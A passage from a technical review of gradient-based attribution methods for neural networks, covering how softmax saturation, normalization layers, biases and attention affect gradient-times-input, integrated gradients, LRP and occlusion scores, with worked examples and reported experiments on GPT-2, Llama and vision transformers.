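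Saturation causes errors in trained language models too. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an internal activation with its value on another prompt. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, so it is GI with a different baseline. The researchers compared it with actual replacements in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Many of the activations that the estimate wrongly ranked as unimportant were queries and keys whose replacement moved a large share of the attention. When the researchers recomputed the softmax exactly and kept the gradient for everything after it, most of these errors disappeared, which is good evidence that the softmax had caused them.

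The gradient can vanish without saturation. Edin and colleagues derive the exact derivative with respect to a score,

∂f/∂sⱼ = pⱼ Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where gₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weight on token k. It is close to zero if nearly all the weight is on one token, but also if the tokens that share the weight have the same effect on the output. Their example has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other token and leaves the output at 1. Only suppressing both changes it.

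Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They looked for it in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters and found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and task. These counts depend on thresholds they chose, such as a minimum weight of 0.01. In these cases, a near-zero attribution score is not simply a mistake, because occluding one attention score gives the same answer. But it is misleading if one wants to know what the two tokens do together, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer depends on which effect one wants to measure.

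You et al. point to a third case, in which the scores are large but nearly equal. Suppose two tokens with values 0 and 2 both have a score of 10, so the output is 1. GI for the second score is 10 · ¼ · 2 = 5, but setting that score to zero lowers the output by only about 1, from 1 to nearly 0. GI therefore overstates the effect of this score fivefold, whereas it greatly understates the effect of the scores in a saturated head.

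### Normalized queries and position encodings

Some recent models normalize the queries and keys before multiplying them. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced this to make the softmax less prone to saturation. The method replaces the dot product with a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by a learned factor so that the head can still concentrate its attention. The softmax can still saturate if this factor is large.

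*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 both use query-key normalization, usually with RMSNorm. It also shows that, apart from RMSNorm's ε, normalized queries and keys don't depend on the length of the vector they come from. Scaling the head's input then leaves the attention pattern unchanged and scales only the values, so the α² effect disappears. If the projections have no biases, the head is practically homogeneous of degree 1, so its GI scores sum to its output and agree with IG from a zero baseline.

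Tao and colleagues also tested how much models rely on these lengths by swapping the lengths of the keys between texts in language models with 190 million parameters. The swap raised the prediction loss by 0.188 with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with query-key normalization. The normalization therefore changes what the model can compute as well as how its attributions behave. But it doesn't make the head linear, so occlusion and Shapley values can still disagree with GI.

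A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens, which it can add to the token embeddings at the input or apply inside attention. If it adds a position vector to each embedding, part of the relevance belongs to the position. Lemma 3.1 of *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) states that conservation fails when an explanation leaves that part out.

Rotary encoding, used in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A rotation is linear, so the scores stay linear in each token and Proposition 3.1 still applies. ALiBi, which also acts inside attention, adds a distance penalty to the scores. Attention at a zero input then favours nearby tokens instead of being uniform, so the default pattern that acts as a bias contains information about position.

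### The softmax at the output

A classifier or language model has one more softmax at the end, which turns its logits into probabilities. Users can avoid it by explaining a logit instead of a probability, but that answers a different question. For example, if classes A and B have logits z_A = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and z_B = 3x₂, then at the input (1, 1) the logits are 5 and 3, and the probability of A is 0.88.

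| Quantity explained | Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | GI or IG | 2 | 3 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | GI or IG | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of A | GI | 0.21 | 0 |
| Probability of A | IG | 0.38 | 0 |

The feature x₂ raises both logits equally, so it does not affect the choice between A and B. It still gets the highest score when A's logit is explained alone. Adding the same amount to every logit changes each logit but not the probabilities or the differences between logits.

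*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit of a classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) notes that such a shift can also reverse the sign of a feature's contribution.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on an image classifier by making all its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The test used Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer. Heatmaps for the logits became badly distorted, while those for the probabilities did not change. The result shows that a logit contains information that doesn't affect the prediction. It is consistent with implementation invariance,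 because the altered network computes different logits.

Yet maps made from single logits often look sensible in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit may partly reflect how typical an image is of its class, although the training objective doesn't explicitly require this. When they trained classifiers to strengthen this connection, the gradients became more structured and explained the predictions better, and weakening it had the opposite effect. If they are right, a logit map can look convincing partly because it shows what the class looks like rather than what separates it from other classes.

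Explaining a probability p instead of a logit brings back saturation, because the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit by p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at p = 0.999 (*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, 2020). With two classes, this shrinks every feature's GI attribution by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. IG is less affected because its path also includes inputs where p is not close to 0 or 1. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas therefore favour probabilities for path methods such as IG, but accept logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients.

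With more than two classes, an explanation of a probability combines several comparisons. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves this for Grad-CAM, and the same algebra gives, for GI,

GI(p_c) = p_c Σₖ pₖ [GI(z_c) − GI(zₖ)]

Each rival class k counts in proportion to its probability, so the explanation mostly compares the chosen class with its closest competitors.

Probabilities are also harder than logits to divide among layers. With the final norm held constant, the layers' contributions to a logit add up, but their effects on a probability do not. Nguyen's IG-Lens makes the contributions add up again by including the softmax in the integration. For the word "capital" in an answer about Vietnam, the path up to layer 12 of a small Llama model accounted for 0.96 of a probability close to 1. However, this sum leaves out what a layer contributes through later layers.

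Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both the common shift and the saturation of the final softmax, but the user has to choose which alternative output to compare against. Sometimes the task makes the choice obvious. Arras and colleagues test attribution methods on subject-verb agreement by explaining the difference between the logits of a verb's singular and plural forms. Any effect a word has equally on both logits cancels, which leaves the evidence for grammatical number. An open-ended prediction over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens often has no obvious alternative, and a different choice can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

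## Experiments that remove a component from the network

The small examples show how biases, normalization and attention affect the scores separately. A real network contains several of these components, so any of them could cause the methods to disagree. Researchers can test whether one does by removing it, retraining the network so that it still works, and checking whether the methods agree more closely.

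### Image classifiers without biases

Hesse and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this kind. They trained the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, once in the usual form and once with every bias deleted. They then compared GI with IG from a zero baseline on the validation images. Their measure takes the difference for each input value relative to the IG score,

|IGᵢ − GIᵢ| / |IGᵢ|

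and averages it over all values and images. In the two-unit network with biases, where GI gave (4, 2) and IG gave (1, 2), the difference is 300 per cent for x₁ and zero for x₂, or 150 per cent on average. A GI map consisting only of zeros would score exactly 100 per cent.

| Network | GI–IG difference, with biases | GI–IG difference, without | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without |
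|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG-16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

With biases, GI differs from IG by about 100 per cent on this measure, as much as a blank map would. Without biases, the difference almost disappears, and the networks' top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones) falls by at most 1.44 percentage points. The measure doesn't distinguish errors of scale from errors of ranking, since a GI map exactly twice as large as the IG map would also score 100 per cent. We therefore can't infer from the large values how often the two methods picked out different pixels.

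The test works only if nothing else in the network breaks homogeneity, and the BatchNorm in a standard ResNet-50 would. Hesse and colleagues instead used Fixup, a 2019 variant by Zhang, Dauphin and Ma. It trains without normalization by using a carefully scaled initialization and single learned numbers as biases. The bias-free version removes these biases too.

Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.2 per cent for AlexNet to the numerical approximation of IG with 128 steps. Too few steps can't be the reason, because the gradient of a bias-free network is constant along the path, so one step would be enough. More likely causes are rounding or a gradient taken at the zero image, where every ReLU has an input of zero and its derivative is undefined.

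They also checked homogeneity without using attributions. When they reduced the images' contrast by multiplying every value by a constant, the ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy, while the bias-free one lost none. This is expected of a homogeneous network, because rescaling the image rescales all the logits equally and leaves their order unchanged.

The experiment doesn't show which method was wrong on the ordinary networks. Hesse and colleagues tested attributions by blurring pixels in order of importance, and GI and IG did equally well on the bias-free AlexNet, but they reported no GI result for the ordinary AlexNet. They also didn't test occlusion or Shapley values. There is no reason to expect these to agree with GI and IG on bias-free networks, since both differ from GI on ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has no bias.

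Deleting biases also did little harm to the performance of a small network that used medical survey data to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. Hesse and colleagues still advise checking each model before deleting its biases, because a network without biases must return zero for a zero input, which won't suit every task.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In language models, the obvious component to remove is LayerNorm. Heimersheim (2024) observed in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the standard deviation LayerNorm divides by varies little between tokens, except at the first token of a text and the markers between texts, so a constant might replace it. Making this replacement in all layers at once damaged GPT-2 Small beyond repair, but making it one layer at a time, with some training after each step, worked. The procedure took about 500 million tokens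 of text and two hours on one processor.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each LayerNorm becomes

γ · (x − mean(x)) / σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation at the moment of replacement and stays fixed from then on. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the new layer is affine. The order of removal was:

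1. the norms before the feedforward layers, from the first block to the last;
2. the norms on the path to the queries and keys;
3. the norms on the path to the values;
4. the final norm before the output.

An extra penalty during training kept the standard deviations of different tokens close together. An earlier version of the method, without this penalty, worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger GPT-2 models.

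*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) replaces the layer-by-layer schedule with one gate g that removes all the chosen norms together. Each layer outputs g times its normalized value plus (1 − g) times a fixed rescaling, and g falls gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the prediction loss on held-out web text, where lower is better. The comparison models had the same kind of fine-tuning but kept their norms.

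| GPT-2 size | Norms kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All but the final norm removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

Removing normalization makes the model's predictions slightly worse. Heimersheim's best model had a loss 0.05 higher, which he estimated is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million parameters to 93 million. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the difference. On a broader collection of text, their XL model's average loss rose to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on three of 10,000 sequences, which contained characters or combinations of characters missing from its fine-tuning data.

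The final norm is the hardest to remove because its output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, which is also why it breaks conservation. A model with a final norm therefore can't lower its loss just by lengthening that vector. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that without the final norm, lengthening the vector lowers the loss whenever the correct word already has the highest logit, and in their experiments the logits grew rapidly. They counter this with a penalty that holds the length near a fixed target. Their more stable option keeps the final norm, but the GI total at the last hidden vector is then still zero, so this option does little to restore conservation.

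### One error disappears and another stays

Every attention head and feedforward layer in GPT-2 adds its output to a running vector, and the final norm and one matrix turn the final vector into logits. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's contribution to a logit by passing the head's output through the final norm, with the divisor held constant, and then through the matrix. The true direct effect is an occlusion score, which is the change in the logit after subtracting the head's output from the final vector and applying the norm again. Both methods leave out the head's effects through later layers.

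Holding RMSNorm's divisor fixed can give a different estimate of a head's effect than removing the head. Suppose a head adds (2, 0) to (1, 4), so that the norm receives (3, 4) and its first output is 0.849. With the divisor held at 3.536, the head contributes 0.566 to that output. Without the head, the norm would receive (1, 4) and output 0.343, so the true effect is 0.506. The fixed-divisor estimate is 12 per cent too high because the head also increases the divisor.

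Baroni and colleagues measured this error for all the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts, as a share of the average size of the true effect. It was 49 per cent in the original model, 58 per cent in a model fine-tuned with its norms in place, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The fine-tuned control shows that additional training alone did not remove the error. The error must be zero without LayerNorm, because only an affine map remains between the final vector and the logits, and all these methods must agree on an affine map. The 49 per cent is more informative because it shows how much one norm at the end of the network distorts a widely used estimate.

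Removing LayerNorm did not, however, improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in an activation from another prompt. Researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a main source of the method's errors, because the gradient vanishes for any change that points along the activation vector. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model must identify which of two named people receives an object. They replaced the whole running vector before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly, and compared the estimates with the actual effects. Averaged over layers, the change from removing LayerNorm was −0.026 (slightly worse), with a standard deviation of 0.082.

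They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities, but don't test which ones. GPT-2 still contains GELU, the softmax, and the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values. Attention is the most likely source, because recomputing the softmax exactly removed most of the worst errors for queries and keys in Pythia-12B.

That doesn't rule out LayerNorm as a cause, for two reasons. If LayerNorm and attention are each enough to make the estimate inaccurate, removing only one will change little, just as suppressing one of two equally good tokens leaves an attention head's output unchanged. Removing the norms also makes attention less well behaved, because the attention pattern then changes with the length of the input vectors.

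As a whole, GPT-2 without LayerNorm meets none of the conditions for agreement. Its biases keep it from being homogeneous, and its smooth activations and products keep it from being locally affine. The GI total no longer has to be zero where each norm was, but no theorem makes it equal to the output. Baroni and colleagues didn't compare GI with IG or check conservation from the input to the logits, so LayerNorm's effect on either remains untested in their models.

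### Removing softmax and GELU as well

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, went further by changing the softmax, activation function and normalization in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The aim was to prove statements about parts of the network by computer, which is easier when those parts are piecewise linear. The study doesn't compute attributions. Replacing the softmax with sparsemax, which picks the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores, raised the loss from 3.134 to 3.197. Replacing GELU with leaky ReLU made no measurable difference, and then removing all 25 LayerNorms raised the loss by 0.009.

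The products are still there, though. For two scores, sparsemax shifts weight in proportion to their difference until one weight reaches zero, at a difference of 1. In the earlier head with tokens 0 and 2, a query of 0.25 gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and an output of 1.5, but the GI scores sum to 2.5. With a query of 1, all the weight is on the second token and the output is 2. GI then gives the query exactly zero, while IG gives it 0.24 and occlusion gives it 1. Sparsemax therefore saturates completely, at scores where the softmax would still have a nonzero gradient.

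Somani identifies these products as the remaining obstacle to verification as well, and avoids them by replacing a learned attention head with a fixed rule that uses only the identity and position of the tokens. The attention weights are then constant for any given prompt. The verified part of the model decides whether a quotation should close with a single or a double mark, and runs from the embedding through one feedforward layer and this head to the logits. It is locally affine, with leaky ReLU as its only nonlinearity, so GI and LRP-ε would agree on it, but the fixed rule has replaced most of the attention mechanism that people wanted to explain.

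### Building networks from other parts

Another approach is to train a network with a different part from the start. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace every normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh,

γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number per layer. They trained LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The training loss came within 0.01 of that of the same models with RMSNorm, and the average score on 15 tasks was the same. This is much stronger evidence about scale than anything available for removal after training, which in both GPT-2 studies stops at 1.5 billion parameters.

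Dynamic Tanh transforms each activation separately, so one activation no longer affects how another is scaled. *SCALAR* (2025) uses this property to compute all the derivatives of a feedforward block, replacing LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh in small language models. But tanh levels off, so GI falls short of the output for large activations. When β is zero, the function passes through the origin, which keeps LRP-ε equal to DeepLIFT at that layer. A nonzero learned β acts as a bias and breaks this equality.

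Its successors differ on these points. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by an approximation, and proposes an alternative based on the inverse square root unit, x/√(1 + x²), that handles outliers more like normalization does. This unit is RMSNorm applied to one activation with ε = 1. GI therefore recovers only 1/(1 + x²) of its output, which is a tenth at x = 3. The same formula describes how relevance collapses at LayerNorm.

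In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched many such curves and chose erf(αx + s), where erf is an S-shaped function related to the normal distribution and s is a learned shift. In a GPT-2 trained from scratch, it matched LayerNorm's loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. The shift makes attribution harder than with Dynamic Tanh, because the output at zero is no longer zero even without β. This breaks the condition for LRP-ε to equal DeepLIFT and makes LRP-ε's ratio unstable near zero, as with the sigmoid.

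Chen and colleagues also tried a plain linear function, which would have been ideal for attribution, but their image transformer failed to train with it. With the same function clipped at −1 and 1, the model trained well and reached 82.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 82.3 for LayerNorm. The clipped function is locally affine. GI and LRP-ε agree on it inside the limits but disagree beyond them, where its slope is zero but its ratio of output to input is not. Linear replacements have so far worked only in models first trained with normalization.

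B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, change the weighted sum instead. For a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B the output shrinks unless the two vectors point in similar directions, so training pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that matter. The cosine has degree 0 and the weighted sum has degree 1, so a stack of such units without biases is homogeneous of degree 1 and GI equals IG from zero. But the cosine changes with the input, so the unit is not locally affine.

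The table shows each of these parts applied to the input (3, 4), with an explanation of the first output. The B-cos unit has B = 2 and w = (1, 0), and γ = 1 and β = 0 throughout.

| Part | Output | GI | IG from zero | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.85 | (0.54, −0.54) | (4.49, −3.65) | (0.85, −0.57) |
| Fixed divisor of 3.536 | 0.85 | (0.85, 0) | (0.85, 0) | (0.85, 0) |
| Dynamic Tanh, α = 0.5 | 0.91 | (0.27, 0) | (0.91, 0) | (0.91, 0) |
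| Inverse square root unit | 0.95 | (0.09, 0) | (0.95, 0) | (0.95, 0) |
| B-cos unit | 1.80 | (2.95, −1.15) | (2.95, −1.15) | (1.80, −1.20) |

All the methods agree only for the fixed divisor. For the element-wise curves, IG agrees with occlusion but not with GI, while for the B-cos unit it agrees with GI but not with occlusion. B-cos networks have their own explanation method, which treats the cosine factor as a constant and here gives (1.8, 0). This attribution sums to the output but differs from all those in the last row, because it doesn't account for x₂ turning the input away from w.

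### Whether the explanations carry over

The obvious objection to these experiments is that a retrained network is a different network, so even exact explanations of it may not apply to the original model.

How serious this objection is depends on what the modified network is for. It doesn't apply if people will use the modified network itself, as they could with a bias-free classifier, a B-cos network or a language model with Dynamic Tanh. The only question then is whether the network performs well enough. The objection also doesn't much weaken Hesse and colleagues' result as a test of cause. The networks in each pair differ in all their weights, but the theorem predicts agreement for any weights as long as there are no biases, and the methods agreed in all three architectures.

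The problem is much more serious when researchers study the modified network in place of the original, as some hope to do with GPT-2 without LayerNorm. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings would transfer. Baroni and colleagues describe the internals as similar but advise caution, and they measured several differences. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to nearly ten times the length of the others, but without LayerNorm it stays about the same length. The share of attention heads that put at least 30 per cent of their attention on the first token fell from 55 to 45 per cent. Three neurons that regulate the model's confidence through the final norm stopped having any effect, and the model became overconfident. An explanation of how GPT-2 handles uncertainty would therefore be wrong if it were based on the modified model.

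Somani replaced attention heads with fixed rules, then trained the whole model to restore its behaviour. The model learned to get the right answers without using the rules. The larger model already had a second way to reach those answers before any retraining, since the original network still made 1,256 of 1,280 decisions correctly with both of the heads in question removed. Similar behaviour before and after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the same parts produce it.

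Two networks with similar loss can also give different attributions to the input. Implementation invariance guarantees equal scores only for networks that compute exactly the same function, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different gradients. If the outputs of two networks differ by at most δ on every input that occlusion or Shapley values evaluate, the resulting scores differ by at most 2δ. GI and IG have no such bound. But the bound requires the networks to agree to within δ even on texts with words deleted or set to zero, and the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure that.

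## Propagation rules that hold attention and normalization constant

One can change only the backward pass of a network, without retraining it. Ali and colleagues did this in 2022 with two rules, one for attention heads and one for LayerNorm. Each rule treats a quantity that the network computes from its input as a fixed weight.

### The two rules

Once an attention head has computed its weights, its output is an ordinary weighted sum of token vectors. The attention-head rule (AH-rule) takes those weights as given, which turns the head into a linear layer. It then shares the relevance of each output yⱼ in proportion to what each token contributed:

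R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [pᵢⱼxᵢ / Σₖ pₖⱼxₖ] · R(yⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the weight that position j puts on token i, and the rule applies to each coordinate of the vectors separately. Queries and keys don't appear in this linear map, so they receive no relevance. A token can still receive relevance through its value vector.

The LayerNorm rule (LN-rule) holds the divisor constant but keeps the subtraction of the mean. The layer then computes αCx, where α is one over the divisor and C is the matrix that subtracts the mean. For N activations, C has 1 − 1/N on its diagonal and −1/N everywhere else. The rule is

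R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [Cⱼᵢxᵢ / Σₖ Cⱼₖxₖ] · R(yⱼ)

and α cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. For the activations (3, 4), LayerNorm's first output is −1, and the LN-rule gives scores of 3 and −4. GI gives zero to both, because small changes in two unequal activations leave LayerNorm's outputs at −1 and 1. RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean, so there each output passes its relevance straight down to the activation it came from.

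Detaching the attention weights and the normalization divisors and then running GI gives the same result as programming these formulas, because GI and LRP-ε share relevance identically in a linear layer. The prediction stays the same, and the backward pass needs slightly less computation because it skips the softmax. In Ali and colleagues' timings on film reviews, one explanation took 0.012 seconds with both rules and 0.017 seconds with GI alone.

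The table applies the rules to the earlier examples. For the attention head, which has tokens x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, it lists scores for the query q and for x₂. The last row is for the first output of RMSNorm at (3, 4).

| Case | Output | GI | AH-rule or LN-rule | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, q = 1 | 1.76 | (0.42, 2.18) | (0, 1.76) | (0.76, 1.76) |
| Attention, q = −1 | 0.24 | (−0.42, −0.18) | (0, 0.24) | (−0.76, 0.24) |
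| Attention, q = 5 | 2.00 | (0.001, 2.001) | (0, 2.00) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| RMSNorm | 0.849 | (0.543, −0.543) | (0.849, 0) | (0.849, −0.566) |

The rules give the correct total in every row and fix the sign of x₂, which GI gets wrong when q = −1. But an input that acts only through an attention weight or a divisor gets an attribution of exactly zero, even when removing it would change the output a lot.

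The LN-rule also corrects the negative total that a final norm can produce. In the earlier example, where a branch added (2, 0) to the token vector (1, 4), the token vector gets 0.283 instead of −0.362, and the branch gets 0.566.

### Tests on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues first checked how closely the scores summed to the output on the two transformers for which GI had done badly. With both rules, the sums were much closer to the output. They thought biases in the linear layers probably explained the small remaining differences.

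They then tested the feature rankings on nine datasets. For text, they began with a sequence of "unknown" tokens and restored the real words one at a time, highest score first. For molecules and digits, represented as graphs, they added nodes to an empty graph. The numbers summarize the probability of the correct class over the whole process, so a higher number means fewer top-ranked features were enough to produce the prediction.

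| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | BACE (molecules) | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI | .847 | .920 | .646 | .728 |
| AH-rule only | .855 | .911 | .645 | .737 |
| LN-rule only | .907 | .935 | .702 | .777 |
| Both rules | .908 | .939 | .707 | .783 |

The LN-rule alone gives about nine tenths of the average improvement. The AH-rule alone gives little improvement and slightly lowers the result on IMDB and BACE. This may be because relevance propagated correctly through an attention head still has to pass through a LayerNorm, where each token's total relevance drops to zero.

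A second test supports this. Ali and colleagues replaced words in order of score, smallest first, and measured the squared change in the output, which should stay low if those words are unimportant. On SST-2 the squared change was 2.10 for GI, 2.02 with the AH-rule, 1.78 with the LN-rule and 1.56 with both. The AH-rule reduced it by 0.08 on its own but by 0.22 when added to the LN-rule. On three of the nine datasets, adding only the AH-rule increased the squared change.

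### Extending the repair to every product

The AH-rule and LN-rule leave smooth activations and gated feedforward layers as they are. LibraGrad, a 2024 method by Mehri and colleagues, corrects these too. It aims to satisfy the identity that Srinivas and Fleuret proved for ReLU networks, in which the GI scores of the inputs and biases together sum to the output. Mehri and colleagues call a function with this property FullGrad-complete.

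They prove that every locally affine function is FullGrad-complete and that adding or chaining complete functions preserves completeness. In a chain, the outer function's output is the sum of contributions from its own biases and its inputs. Those inputs are the inner function's outputs, which are in turn sums of contributions from the inner function's biases and features, so all the contributions still add up to the final output. The result for sums covers residual connections.

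Products and quotients are the exceptions, with totals of twice the output and zero. For a product f = f₁ · f₂, Mehri and colleagues put weights a and b on the two terms of the product rule:

∂f/∂x → a · f₂ · ∂f₁/∂x + b · f₁ · ∂f₂/∂x, with a + b = 1

If both factors are complete, the total becomes a · f₁f₂ + b · f₁f₂, which is the output. Setting a to zero holds f₁ constant, and then only f₂ has to be complete. The quotient f₁/f₂ is the product of f₁ and 1/f₂, so one can hold 1/f₂ constant in the same way.

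LibraGrad therefore detaches the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor, as Ali and colleagues do. For GELU and SiLU, it detaches the gate, which replaces the slope with the ratio that LRP-ε uses. For SwiGLU, it also halves the gradient of each branch. The earlier unit with g = 1 and u = 2 outputs 1.46, and g and u now each get 0.73, the same as their Shapley values.

Mehri and colleagues tested the corrections on ViT-B, a vision transformer, by removing parts of each image from highest score to lowest. Higher numbers mean the classifier's accuracy fell faster. FullGrad+ is a variant of FullGrad that adds up the GI maps of all layers as well as the bias terms.

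| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | MURA (X-rays) | Pets | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 34.4 | 67.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 37.0 |
| GI with LibraGrad | 38.6 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 38.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 80.1 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 63.1 | 87.6 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 62.8 |

The corrections help FullGrad+ a great deal but GI very little, and on the X-rays they make GI worse. These ViT-B results are not typical, though. Across seven other vision transformers, the corrections raised GI's average score from 30.7 to 45.1 and FullGrad+'s from 40.6 to 64.2.

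Mehri and colleagues also left out individual corrections on one of those models, EVA2-S, which has SwiGLU layers.

| Corrections left out of FullGrad+ | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 |
| GELU or SiLU gates | 71.6 |
| SwiGLU halving | 67.0 |
| Attention | 65.2 |
| LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| Attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| All | 48.0 |

As in Ali and colleagues' tests, correcting for normalization matters most. Correcting attention but not LayerNorm is also worse than correcting neither, which fits the AH-rule's poor results when used alone. The effect of each correction therefore depends on the others, and applying only some of them can make an explanation worse.

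### What a correct total is worth

Both groups designed their rules to restore conservation, and the rules improved most rankings, but this doesn't show that the correct total caused the improvement. Multiplying all of GI's scores by the same factor can also make them conserve the output. If that factor is positive, the ranking doesn't change, and neither does the result of any test that depends only on the ranking. Rules that conserve relevance layer by layer can do better because they change the relative weights of paths through the network.

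FullGrad+ is evidence against treating scores that sum to the output as the goal. It adds the relevance found at one layer to the relevance found at the next, so its scores don't sum to the output even with LibraGrad. Yet corrected FullGrad+ did best on average, and even uncorrected FullGrad+ beat corrected GI on ViT-B by 48.1 to 38.1.

Mehri and colleagues also measured how far the sum of the scores was from the logit on the seven other models. The average error was 8.3 for GI and 216 for Ali and colleagues' method. Yet that method ranked image regions better on the same models, with a deletion result of 39.8 against GI's 30.7. GI's smaller error isn't a sign of quality, because if normalization drives the sum towards zero, the error can't be much larger than the logit.

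Biases probably explain much of the larger error. DecompX, which Mehri and colleagues also ran without bias terms, had an average error of 199 and did worst on the same model, EVA2-S. FullGrad with LibraGrad counts the biases and had an error of 0.0. But leaving the biases out of corrected FullGrad+ lowered its deletion result on EVA2-S only from 71.7 to 71.5, so even a very large bias share can have almost no effect on the ranking.

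The total matters more when someone wants to compare groups of features. In *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) used clinical notes, vital signs and records of events such as lab results to predict whether intensive-care patients would die. They used a version of GI with a conserving rule for transformers so they could compare what each kind of data contributed. If a normalization layer reduced the total to zero for the notes but not for the vital signs, that comparison would be meaningless.

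### A matrix that reproduces the output

Many recent language models have no biases in their linear layers. If one detaches the right quantity in every nonlinear part of such a model, the whole model becomes a linear map for the given input. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), computed this map, the "detached Jacobian". It consists of one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each token, and the model's output vector is

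y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the token's embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns.

In Golden's double-precision calculations on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the matrices reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian's error was far larger. The paper's earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, which suggests that the remaining error is only rounding.

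Golden notes that the matrices are accurate only at the exact input and change greatly a short distance away. These models are therefore not locally affine, despite the earlier title, so the later version calls the map "pointwise" linear.

The tiny error is also little evidence that the explanation is correct. Each part of the model has the form A(x) · x, so multiplying all the A(x) together and applying the product to the input must give the output, even in a network with random weights. The tiny error shows that the code is right and the calculation leaves nothing out, but not which words mattered.

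In fact, infinitely many matrices pass the same test. If Ax = y and B is any matrix with Bx = 0, then (A + B)x = y as well. For one output and d features, d − 1 numbers remain free. RMSNorm at (3, 4) shows how different the choices can be. Dividing each method's scores by the activations gives the row of numbers that the method implicitly applies to the input:

| Method | Row | Scores for the first output |
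|---|---|---|
| LN-rule | (0.283, 0) | (0.849, 0) |
| Shapley value | (0.377, −0.071) | (1.131, −0.283) |
| IG from zero, ε = 10⁻⁵ | (1.50, −0.91) | (4.49, −3.65) |

All three rows give the correct output, apart from rounding, but they disagree about whether x₂ matters.

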